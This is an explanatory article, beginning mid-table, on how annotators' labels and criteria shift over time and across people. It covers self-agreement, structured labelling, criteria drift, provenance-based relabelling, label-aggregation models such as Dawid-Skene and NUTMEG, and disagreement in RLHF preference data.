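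| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People contradicted themselves on about 26% of items, more than three-quarters as often as they contradicted someone else. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary items would probably be higher. Every individual's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers don't explain the result. Another 14 people started the study but didn't finish it, and those who finished were probably more conscientious.

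Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify the causes by comparing self-agreement with agreement between annotators. If people contradict each other but not themselves, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To test this, two researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks were not significantly related to the two agreement measures. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task). Such unreliable marks could hardly have confirmed the idea even if it is right, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

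Self-agreement also depends on the time between sessions. After a few minutes, people may remember their earlier answer. Abercrombie and colleagues review two older studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew, in one case from minutes to days and in the other from a week to a month. Concept evolution could explain this, but so could forgetting, since someone who can't remember how they settled a close case has to settle it again. Few projects have data that could separate the two explanations. Among more than 80,000 papers on language technology, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported self-agreement, and most of those that gave the interval had repeated the items within a single session.

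### Grouping hard cases before deciding

Ordinary labelling tools offer fixed choices such as "cat" and "not cat". An annotator who sees a lion has to decide at once whether it counts, and may decide differently when the next lion appears 50 pictures later. Kulesza and colleagues proposed an alternative, *structured labelling*, which lets people create groups within each category and tag them with names.

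In Amershi's example, clear cases go into "definitely cat" and "definitely not cat", while harder ones go into groups such as "lions", "blogs" and "cat poster". The tag reminds the annotator of the earlier decision. Annotators can move, merge or split groups at any time, so they can postpone a final decision until they have seen more cases of that kind. If they later decide that lions count as cats, they move the whole group. An assisted version of the tool recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items for comparison.

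A moderator could save a lot of rereading this way. Suppose they have labelled 120 posts as abusive and then decide that quoting a slur to condemn it is acceptable. With plain labels, they have to look through all 120 posts to find the 15 that do this. If they had kept a "quoted slurs" group, they could relabel those 15 in one step.

In a controlled laboratory study, people revised their labels significantly more often with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. They also labelled more consistently and preferred the structured method. The additional revisions are a good sign because they suggest that people applied new decisions to items they had already labelled. The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because putting similar items together makes it easier to give them the same label, whether or not that label matches what the person meant.

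The groups also keep information that a plain label loses. Amershi points out that a developer can measure a model's accuracy on each group. A classifier that does well on house cats and badly on lions may have learned a different concept from the annotator's, and an overall accuracy score could hide this.

### Whether the later labels are better

If people learn as they label, a project might do best to keep only their later labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied this with 25 people who labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues by choosing from 20 influence techniques, spent two weeks labelling about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

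A dialogue can contain several techniques, so the researchers measured how much the sets of labels overlapped. If someone first chooses "flattery" and "liking", and later "flattery" and "labeling", the overlap is 1/3, because the sets share one of three techniques. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with this measure, averaged 0.442 between a person's first and second answers. It was 0.514 for the experts and 0.394 for everyone else.

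The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. They kept 75% for "door-in-the-face", which means making an excessive request so that a smaller one seems reasonable, and just 40.8% for "liking". People most often replaced "liking" with "labeling". In social psychology, "liking" usually means exploiting someone's fondness for another person, and "labeling" means telling people they have a trait so that they will live up to it. Use of "labeling" rose by 46.4%, while use of "liking" fell by 25.2%.

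Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones. Random slips would not favour one direction so strongly, so some definitions probably changed. However, annotators replaced "liking" directly with "labeling" only 15 times, and a few of the 25 annotators could have made most of those changes.

The researchers then compared models trained on the first labels with models trained on the second labels for the same dialogues. They tested both on the dialogues from the middle two weeks and measured how much each model's labels overlapped with those most annotators had chosen.

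| Model | First labels | Second labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with 3 examples in its prompt | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with 10 examples | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the labels | 0.268 | 0.275 |

The second labels were better in every comparison, but the largest gain was only 0.015. When the researchers counted a technique as correct if just two of the five annotators had chosen it, the differences were no longer significant.

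Even a larger gain would not show that the later labels were more accurate, because the same 25 people also produced the test labels. They labelled the first 30 dialogues before a session in which the researchers answered questions about the task, and produced the test labels after it. If that session, or the first days of practice, left everyone with a habit of choosing "labeling" over "liking", the second set of training labels would share that habit with the test labels. Models trained on the second set would then score higher whether the habit was right or wrong.

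The study's other evidence is mixed. Annotators' average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and they became more certain of their answers, but people can also become quick and confident at applying a wrong rule. After the work, they rated their general competence higher but their performance on the task lower. The researchers treat both changes as signs of learning, so it is unclear what self-ratings would have counted as evidence against learning. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that was not significant.

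Their written answers give the best evidence of learning. Experts listed an average of 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.3, and all groups tended to give more detail the second time. They seem to have noticed more in each dialogue. That could help them distinguish two similar techniques, but it doesn't show that they did so correctly.

As a direct test, researchers could show annotators both of their labels for the same dialogue, in random order and without dates, and ask which one they endorse. If annotators usually chose the later label and could explain why, that label would be closer to what they meant. This would show that they stand by the new definition, but not that it is wiser. To measure accuracy as well, researchers could include dialogues written to contain a known technique. Markiewicz and colleagues similarly propose adding tasks with objective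 answers.

### Criteria that change during grading

Definitions can also change within a single session. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people check a language model's outputs automatically. EvalGen proposes criteria, such as a word limit, and writes several checks for each, either as code or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match these grades.

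Nine practitioners with experience of building such systems tried it for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

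Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are by grading. The researchers doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, because people adjust them to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare these people to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. Some of Mocha's users similarly revised their categories after seeing edited sentences.

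One participant twice gave an output a bad grade despite not thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. High self-agreement can therefore hide a change of mind. Letting the participant revise the earlier grades would have been better, because the tool was choosing its checks to fit a standard the participant no longer held.

Criteria drift may not always be an improvement. A person can *overfit* their criteria to the outputs they happened to see, much as a model can overfit its training data. The participants who changed "all" to "most" proper nouns may have realised that an ordinary phrase such as "climate change" can name an entity, in which case they had learned something about their concept. But they may instead have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it.

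Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raise this possibility after studying criteria that people wrote before and after seeing outputs. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services each worked on three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes adding to or revising them while reading three models' answers.

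Reading the answers made people notice features they had previously ignored. The dietitians initially wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they added or revised an average of 4.2. Some new criteria closely followed the answers. When one answer began by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was a good choice. Others were meant to correct the answers. After a model recommended diets that one dietitian considered unsuitable, the dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling by name.

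The study cannot show how much of this was overfitting. Everyone who worked on a request saw the same three answers, so their criteria could be similar because they judged similarly or just because they read the same text. The study also had no comparison group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking about the request without seeing any answers.

A better experiment would randomly assign people different sets of answers, then have them grade new answers from another model. If the revised criteria predicted these grades better than the original criteria, the revisions would reflect something more general than the first few answers. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if time allows, review them afterwards. A team that keeps both versions can test which one better predicts grades on new answers.

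### Finding the labels that a new definition changes

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, uses the term *affected set* for the stored items whose labels a new definition changes:

affected set = {z in D : Q_old(z) ≠ Q_new(z)}

Here D is the collection of stored items, and Q_old(z) and Q_new(z) are the labels that the old and new definitions give to item z. The affected set is therefore the stored items in the disagreement region, where the two definitions give different labels.

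Suppose a bank treats payments of more than 5,000 as suspicious and lowers the threshold to 3,000.

| Payment | Suspicious under the old rule | Suspicious under the new rule | Old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | no | no | still correct |
| 3,000 | no | no | still correct |
| 4,200 | no | yes | now wrong |
| 5,000 | no | yes | now wrong |
| 7,000 | yes | yes | still correct |

Only payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000 need a new label. If 6,000 of the bank's 100,000 stored payments exceed 3,000 and 2,000 exceed 5,000, then 4,000 payments need new labels. The old labels are wrong for these 4,000, which are two-thirds of the 6,000 payments that now count as suspicious. A model trained on the old labels would learn to miss most suspicious payments. The change can still look unimportant because 96% of the old labels remain correct.

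Other conditions in the rule can make the affected set smaller. If a payment is suspicious when it is over the threshold *or* foreign, changing the threshold doesn't affect the labels of foreign payments. If the rule requires both conditions, changing the threshold doesn't affect the labels of domestic payments. For example, if 1,000 of the 4,000 payments between the thresholds are foreign, the affected set has 3,000 payments under the "or" rule and 1,000 under the "and" rule.

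Lamaakal's method uses this reasoning to avoid checking every item again. It relies on *provenance*, a stored record of the conditions that led to each label:

1. A program compares the old and new rules and lists the conditions that changed.
2. It uses the provenance to find items whose labels cannot have changed, such as foreign payments under the "or" rule.
3. It applies the new rule to the remaining items and corrects their labels. If the rule includes a condition that a program cannot evaluate, people label a selection of the unclear items.
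4. It updates the model using the new labels, together with a sample of unchanged items so that the model does not lose what is still correct.
5. It saves each version of the rule and the model in case an old definition returns.

To test the method, Lamaakal created RuleShift-Bench, which applies artificial rule changes to simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and citations between research papers. The table shows averages for five kinds of change, including new thresholds and added or removed conditions.

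| Method | Accuracy | Items checked again | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Check random items | 88.8% | 14.7% | 210 s |
| Check items on which the model is unsure | 90.1% | 14.7% | 226 s |
| Use provenance | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

The method came within half a percentage point of complete relabelling in less than a fifth of the time. It saves less when a new rule affects most items, when the provenance is incomplete, or when conditions depend on one another in complicated ways.

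Some reported figures are hard to reconcile with the procedure. The paper reports that checking a random 14.7% of all items recovered 71.1% of the affected ones, but such a sample should contain only about 14.7% of them. It also reports that the provenance method recovered 94.6%, although it proves that the method should miss nothing when a program can evaluate every condition. The benchmark's exact figures should therefore be read with caution, but the basic advantage does not depend on them, since a team that knows both rules can work out which labels to change.

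The results for rules that need human judgement are the most relevant to annotators. With 32 new human labels, choosing uncertain items from the unclear part of the change gave an average F1 across classes of 89.2%, compared with 85.8% for choosing uncertain items from the whole collection and 83.5% for choosing at random. Knowing where two definitions may differ seems to help a team decide which items to show people, even when the team cannot relabel those items automatically.

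### Changes of mind that nobody wrote down

An annotator's change of mind is harder to correct for than a change to an explicit rule because there are no written definitions to compare. The old definition can only be inferred from the labels, the new one is only in the annotator's head, and nobody knows exactly when the change happened. In interviews for the social influence study, annotators said they had noticed some changes in their interpretations that they could not fully explain.

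Relabelling a random sample may not reveal a changed definition, because ordinary slips can hide it. Suppose a moderator who mislabels 10% of posts decides that quoted slurs are no longer abusive, and 5% of posts quote a slur. If the moderator relabels 200 random posts, about 34 labels will change because of slips and only about 8 because of the new definition. Roughly 25 changes will be from "abusive" to "not abusive" and 17 will be the reverse. The symmetry statistic is 64/42, or about 1.5, well below 3.84.

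It is more efficient to ask the moderator what changed, write it down as a rule, and relabel the posts the rule might apply to. A keyword search could find old posts that contain slurs, and the moderator could then pick out the quotations. In the social influence study, the old "liking" labels would be the first to recheck, since people kept fewer than half of them. A small random sample of other items is still worth checking in case the annotator's explanation is incomplete.

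The groups from structured labelling make this search easier. A tag such as "quoted slurs" records part of the reason for a label, much as provenance does for an explicit rule, so the moderator can go straight to the relevant posts. But the moderator has to tag the posts before changing their mind, which is a reason to group difficult cases even when the definition seems settled.

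## Disagreement among annotators and whose meaning to learn

Most annotation projects have several annotators. Even if each one is consistent, they can contradict one another because they draw the concept's boundary in different places. A team that merges their labels has to decide whose boundary the model should learn, and it often does so unknowingly, by picking a formula for combining labels.

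### Three consistent annotators

Suppose every post has two scores from 0 to 10, one for how insulting it is and one for how threatening it is. Ana calls a post abusive if its insult score is at least 5, Ben if its threat score is at least 5, and Cleo if the two scores total at least 15.

| Insult score | Threat score | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | abusive | not abusive | not abusive | not abusive |
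| 1 | 9 | not abusive | abusive | not abusive | not abusive |
| 6 | 6 | abusive | abusive | not abusive | abusive |
| 9 | 9 | abusive | abusive | abusive | abusive |

The majority label is "abusive" exactly when both scores are at least 5, because the total can't reach 15 otherwise. None of the three annotators holds that concept. If the scores are independent and evenly spread, the majority label differs from Ana's on 25% of posts, from Ben's on 25% and from Cleo's on 12.5%.

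Agreement measures can make these annotators look careless. Ana and Ben agree on half of all posts, the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. Having them label the same posts again would distinguish them from careless annotators, because both would repeat every label.

### Estimating one true label

Majority vote works well if each item has one correct label and annotators make independent mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). But majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one.

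In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight annotators without knowing any correct answers. Their model assumes that each item has a hidden true label and that each annotator has fixed error rates. It estimates both together:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and work out how common each label is and how often each annotator gives label k when the truth is j. Call these p(j) and πₐ(k|j), where a stands for the annotator.
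3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label. For an item to which annotator a gave label kₐ, the probability that the truth is j is proportional to p(j) × Π πₐ(kₐ|j), multiplied over all annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guess, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all posts are abusive. One annotator labels 90% of abusive posts and 10% of harmless posts as abusive, while two others each label 60% of abusive posts and 40% of harmless posts as abusive. If only the first annotator labels a post abusive, the odds that it is abusive are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4, or a probability of 80%, so the model should label it abusive even though the other two annotators did not.

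If the same procedure starts from the majority labels of Ana, Ben and Cleo, it ends up treating Cleo's labels as the truth. Ana and Ben agree whenever Cleo calls a post abusive, so the estimates drift towards Cleo never erring and Ana and Ben each wrongly flagging about 43% of harmless posts. Nothing in the labels shows that Cleo's concept is the right one. The model can only treat differences as errors, so it rates Ana and Ben as unreliable even though both are perfectly consistent.

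Many later methods build on this model. MACE, which language researchers often use, also assumes that each item has one true label. It assumes that an annotator either gives that label or is "spamming", which means choosing a label out of personal habit, regardless of the item.

### Keeping more than one answer

A model can instead learn a separate true label for each group of annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this by extending MACE. In its model, an attentive annotator gives their own group's true label, and the method estimates each group's labels together with each annotator's rate of spamming.

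The NUTMEG paper tested its method on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the share of items on which the groups disagreed rose, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. This is unsurprising, since minority annotators will outnumber the others on only about 6% of items when five people are drawn at random. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, though it did less well for the minority. About a third of items would have no label from a minority annotator (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the method has to infer the minority's labels for them from other items.

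The simulation matched NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares one opinion, but real groups are less uniform. Ana, Ben and Cleo could share an age, gender and nationality, and a method that grouped them by these traits would again merge their concepts into one. Ivey and colleagues note that the groups can also come from patterns in people's labelling, which would suit this case better.

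Other methods predict each annotator's answer. *Jury learning* lets a practitioner choose whose predicted answers count, for example by specifying the make-up of a panel. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the panel altered 14% of toxicity classifications in one study. Jury learning makes the choice of whose meaning to follow visible, but it needs many labels from each annotator, and someone still has to choose the panel.

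A simpler option is to train on the spread of labels. If two of three annotators call a post abusive, its target is q = 2/3. The usual training loss for a predicted probability p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q, so a model that fits perfectly will predict 2/3. This preserves the fact that people disagreed, but not the reason. A prediction of 2/3 could mean that everyone finds the post borderline or that two groups hold firm, opposite views. And if the forum then removes every post with a prediction above 1/2, it has gone back to majority vote. Keeping the spread helps only if somebody uses it, for example to send divided cases to a moderator.

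### Letting the task owner draw the line

In many projects, the annotators' own concepts matter less than what the task owner wants. In Google's Agile Modeling study, a user's own ratings were sometimes more useful than five times as many ratings from a crowd, which shows the value of asking the owner directly. But an owner cannot label everything, and may not know in advance which distinctions to put in the guidelines.

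*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses crowd workers' disagreements to find these distinctions. Several workers first label each item without detailed guidelines. When their labels conflict, they explain their choices, read one another's explanations, and sort the items into named groups. The crowd therefore does the grouping in this version of structured labelling, and the concept's owner decides which groups belong to the concept.

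Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but at a higher initial cost than ordinary crowdsourcing. The groups are reusable, so an owner who later changes the boundary doesn't have to buy new labels. Revolt also produced more accurate labels for less money than versions of the system without collaboration between workers.

With Revolt, Ana, Ben and Cleo would not have to agree. Their explanations would show the owner that insults without threats, threats without insults, and moderate mixtures of both need separate decisions. But the method depends on somebody in the crowd noticing the distinction. If all the workers miss it, their labels will match and the owner will never see the item.

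### Higher agreement through discussion

Annotators can also settle on a shared concept by talking. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two groups of four annotators to label 11,973 online comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, in which members labelled examples, argued about them, and helped rewrite the definitions. Weekly meetings followed for the rest of the ten-week project.

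The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement with agreement in an earlier dataset whose crowd workers had received instructions but no chance to discuss them.

| Quality | Crowd workers | Annotators who discussed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

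The average gain was large, about 0.25, but discussion was only one of several differences. The researchers had interviewed candidates and chosen people who could explain their reasoning. The comments were also different, and the researchers had used a model to select ones likely to show the qualities, which can raise alpha by making the labels more balanced.

It is also unclear whether the annotators came to understand the concepts better or learned to conform. One said that hearing colleagues' approaches helped with difficult comments, which sounds like learning. Another found it hard to get back to being "consistent with the team as a whole", which sounds more like pressure to fit in. The annotators also held a narrow range of political views, and none described themselves as centrist or right of centre, which may have made it easier for them to agree about moral outrage. Schmer-Galunder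 and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures agreement between annotators, not the quality of their labels.

Ana, Ben and Cleo could raise their agreement to 1 by all adopting the rule that both scores must be at least 5. That would be progress if the discussion convinced them, but a loss if Ana still thought a vicious insult was abusive and just got tired of arguing. Asking annotators privately which label they endorse, with no effect on their pay, could help show which happened. Having separate groups discuss the same definition could also help. If the groups reach the same boundary, it probably came from the definition, but if each group agrees internally on a different boundary, its members have mostly learned to match their colleagues.

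### Error to remove or information to keep

Some disagreement is worthless to a model, such as the disagreement that comes from annotators clicking at random. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets that had kept the answers of people who failed quality checks. These people made up 15% of annotators in a dataset on harmful language and 19% in a survey of crowd workers. Removing sincere disagreement can also make sense when a model has to enforce one rule. A forum either removes a post or leaves it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply whichever moderator is on duty. Clearer definitions and a single final decision help make the rule consistent.

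In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) make the classic argument for keeping disagreement. They had crowd workers mark relations between medical terms. For a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". For a sentence saying that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce, workers split between "treats" and "prevents". The split shows that the second sentence is a poor example of either relation, which a single label would hide. Aroyo and Welty recorded how many workers chose each relation for each sentence, and found that these counts stabilised at about 15 workers.

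Aroyo and Welty also argue that detailed guidelines can produce agreement without improving the labels. One well-known set of guidelines treated locations as fixed, so annotators had to mark a woman as located in the capital even though the sentence said she had left to escape its chaos. Following that rule would raise agreement but teach a model something most readers would reject.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Aroyo and Welty also wanted to remove bad annotators. They flagged people who consistently disagreed with the crowd and with every other individual. But such a filter can fail to distinguish careless workers from honest dissenters.

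Fleisig and colleagues tested how well filters based only on people's labels identify honest annotators. They compared MACE, each annotator's average kappa with the others, and CrowdTruth, a set of measures that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work. On the survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than assuming that all of them were honest. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa helped a little when they removed only the few lowest-scoring people. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average labels away from those of the honest annotators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest, although it was designed to respect disagreement.

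The filters failed partly because they looked for random answers. Most spammers were indistinguishable from honest annotators, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always answers "no" will often agree with the crowd if "no" is the usual answer. They will also answer a repeated item the same way each time, so repeating items will not catch them. A few items with indisputable labels, some of them "yes", would be a better test, and would not penalise anyone for an unusual view of borderline cases.

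Munir and colleagues go further in their review of 346 papers. They criticise statistical models that treat annotators as "noisy sensors", because these models count cultural differences as random error. In one study they cite, community members in Chicago rated more tweets from their neighbourhoods as aggressive than student annotators did. If the students had outnumbered the community members, a model that assumes one true label per tweet would probably have counted the community members' local knowledge as a tendency to make mistakes. The example of Ana, Ben and Cleo shows that this can happen even when no annotator makes a mistake.

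The review's other main criticism is that agreement can be false. Workers who risk losing their pay for unusual answers learn to guess "what the requester wants" instead of giving their own judgement. Majority vote then produces a consensus that doesn't exist, and a model of each individual annotator learns answers that the individual doesn't believe. Because the review is a qualitative synthesis, it can't be used to estimate how many labels are affected. Still, the remedy of not tying pay to agreement on items where reasonable people differ is easy enough to adopt without that estimate.

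### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Disagreement also matters where annotators are experts and the stakes are high. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examined what would happen if a hospital trained a model on one consultant's judgement rather than another's. Eleven consultants from the same intensive-care unit had rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and oxygen level. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and applied the models to 2,600 cases from another hospital database.

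The models agreed poorly, with pairwise kappa averaging 0.255 and ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. This was partly because a model can learn little from 60 cases, but the consultants also used the scale differently. One rated 10% of the cases E, and another rated only 1.7% (a single case) E. The difference persisted when these two consultants' models rated new patients, with 11.2% and 1.5% rated E.

The researchers then tested two ways of combining the consultants' ratings. In the test data, half of the patients left intensive care alive within the hour and half died. They counted A as the right answer for the patients who left alive and E for those who died. A model trained on the majority rating of all eleven consultants had an F1 of 0.254. When they included only consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well (F1 above 0.7), the F1 rose to 0.438, higher than that of almost all the individual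 models.

Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that teams should check how "learnable" each expert's labels are before seeking a consensus. This is a sensible way to find experts who apply their rules inconsistently, but labels can be easy to learn and still be wrong. A model could perfectly predict the ratings of a consultant who rated every patient C. An excellent consultant, meanwhile, might use a subtle combination of signs that a model can't learn from 60 examples.

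The improvement is also weak evidence about which consultants had the better concept of severity. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, but the test rewarded models for predicting death or discharge with the two most extreme grades. A model that gave every patient an A would have scored 0.50 and beaten both consensus models. The study is good evidence that the choice of expert changes what a model does, but it gives little support to any particular way of choosing. The researchers call for larger and more balanced datasets, and note that some of the differences they filtered out may be clinically useful.

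### Disagreement in preference data

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train on people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to a prompt, a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers. The concept is "a good answer", and the standard reward model assumes that everyone shares it. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

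P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If 95% of people prefer A, the scores should differ by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If 60% do, the difference should be about 0.4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out the weakness of this approach, which is that disagreement only shrinks the gap between the scores. A small gap can mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good or that two camps strongly prefer different ones. If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority label, even the small gap disappears from the data, and 60% support looks the same as 95%.

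Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per comparison. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, the most frequent cause was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth of cases. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Most of the disagreement thus came from differences of taste or interpretation, which more careful labelling would not remove.

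Standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed. The researchers also trained models that predict a mean and a spread for each answer's reward. Suppose two pairs of answers both have an average difference in reward of 0, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4 for one pair and 2 for the other. The model treats differences between −0.5 and 0.5 as ties and those beyond 1.5 in either direction as strong preferences. It would predict that 79% of people see a tie in the first pair. For the second, it would predict that 20% see a tie and 45% strongly prefer one answer or the other. A standard reward model would give both pairs a difference of 0.

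The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators' preferences and how well it distinguished comparisons with strongly split preferences from the others. On the second measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | Agreement, MultiPref | Detecting splits, MultiPref | Agreement, HelpSteer2 | Detecting splits, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
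| Standard, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

Training a standard model on all the labels did not help it detect splits, even though the data then contained them. Predicting the spread helped without reducing agreement, but 0.615 is still far from reliable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that if the training data show only which answer won, doubling every reward's mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data can't determine either. The paper adds two fixed reference points to determine both, and reports better results on four datasets with split preferences, including for the chatbots trained with the rewards.

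Giving each annotator their own reliability is a weaker solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common version that multiplies the difference in scores between two answers by a number for each annotator. A number close to 0 means that the person chooses almost at random. As long as the numbers are positive, everyone must favour the same answer. If the scores favour long answers, the model can only represent someone who prefers short ones as a person who prefers long ones but chooses inconsistently. This is the same difficulty as Dawid and Skene's. Personalised reward models, which the review also covers, let the scores differ between people or groups.

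Some of the evidence for hidden variety is weaker than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. In one of the paper's examples, both 1957 (the independence of Malaya) and 1963 (the formation of Malaysia) can be acceptable answers to when Malaysia became independent. On 79% of prompts, a majority approved at least two answers, so a method that kept only the winner would discard an answer most people accepted. But participants approved 65% of all answers, and if they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority approval. The 79% figure therefore shows that people often accept several answers, which matters for training, but it doesn't show that cultural differences are the reason. The participants' written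 justifications are better evidence for that.

There is also a case for reducing disagreement before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing opposite preferences led models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Writing down what each comparison was supposed to reward helped avoid such conflicts, and models trained on verified data with clear annotation rules did better on every benchmark tested. Those benchmarks mostly reward agreement with one preferred answer, though, so they would not penalise a model for ignoring a minority. Preserving all disagreement would also preserve noise, because some people have no preference between two answers until an annotation task forces them to choose, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

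If a reward model can detect disagreement among annotators, developers can respond according to its cause. They can fix errors, let users choose how long answers should be, and have the chatbot ask what the user meant when a prompt is unclear. Evaluation has to allow for these clarifying questions too. Zhang and colleagues searched a popular chatbot benchmark, in which a language model acts as the judge, for prompts likely to divide people. They found six unclear prompts where one of the chatbots had asked for clarification, and the judge marked it down in five of them.

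## How inconsistent labels mislead the loop

A wrong label can do more harm in an annotation loop than in an ordinary dataset, where it is one bad example among many. In the loop, the program uses each label to choose the next question, so a single mistake can misdirect many later questions.

### Halving when some answers are wrong

The search for a threshold among 99 forum posts took at most seven answers, provided every answer was right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all seven are right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the number of answers to 21, but each majority is right 97.2% of the time, and all seven are right about 82% of the time.

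One early mistake can spoil the whole search. Suppose the annotator's line is at 60, but they carelessly label the post scoring 50 abusive. The program then looks for the lowest abusive score between 1 and 50, and shows the annotator the posts scoring 25, 38, 44, 47 and 49. The annotator correctly labels all five "not abusive", so the program puts the line at 50. Only a post scoring between 51 and 59 could have exposed the mistake, and the program had already excluded those.

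A single mistake does less damage when the annotator labels posts all along the scale. If the annotator labels the 49 posts with even scores and makes the same mistake at 50, a cut at 60 contradicts one label, while a cut at 50 contradicts four (52, 54, 56 and 58). A learner that minimises contradictions therefore stays close to 60. But this requires 49 labels instead of six. Halving can't catch an earlier mistake because it skips every post whose label follows from earlier answers.

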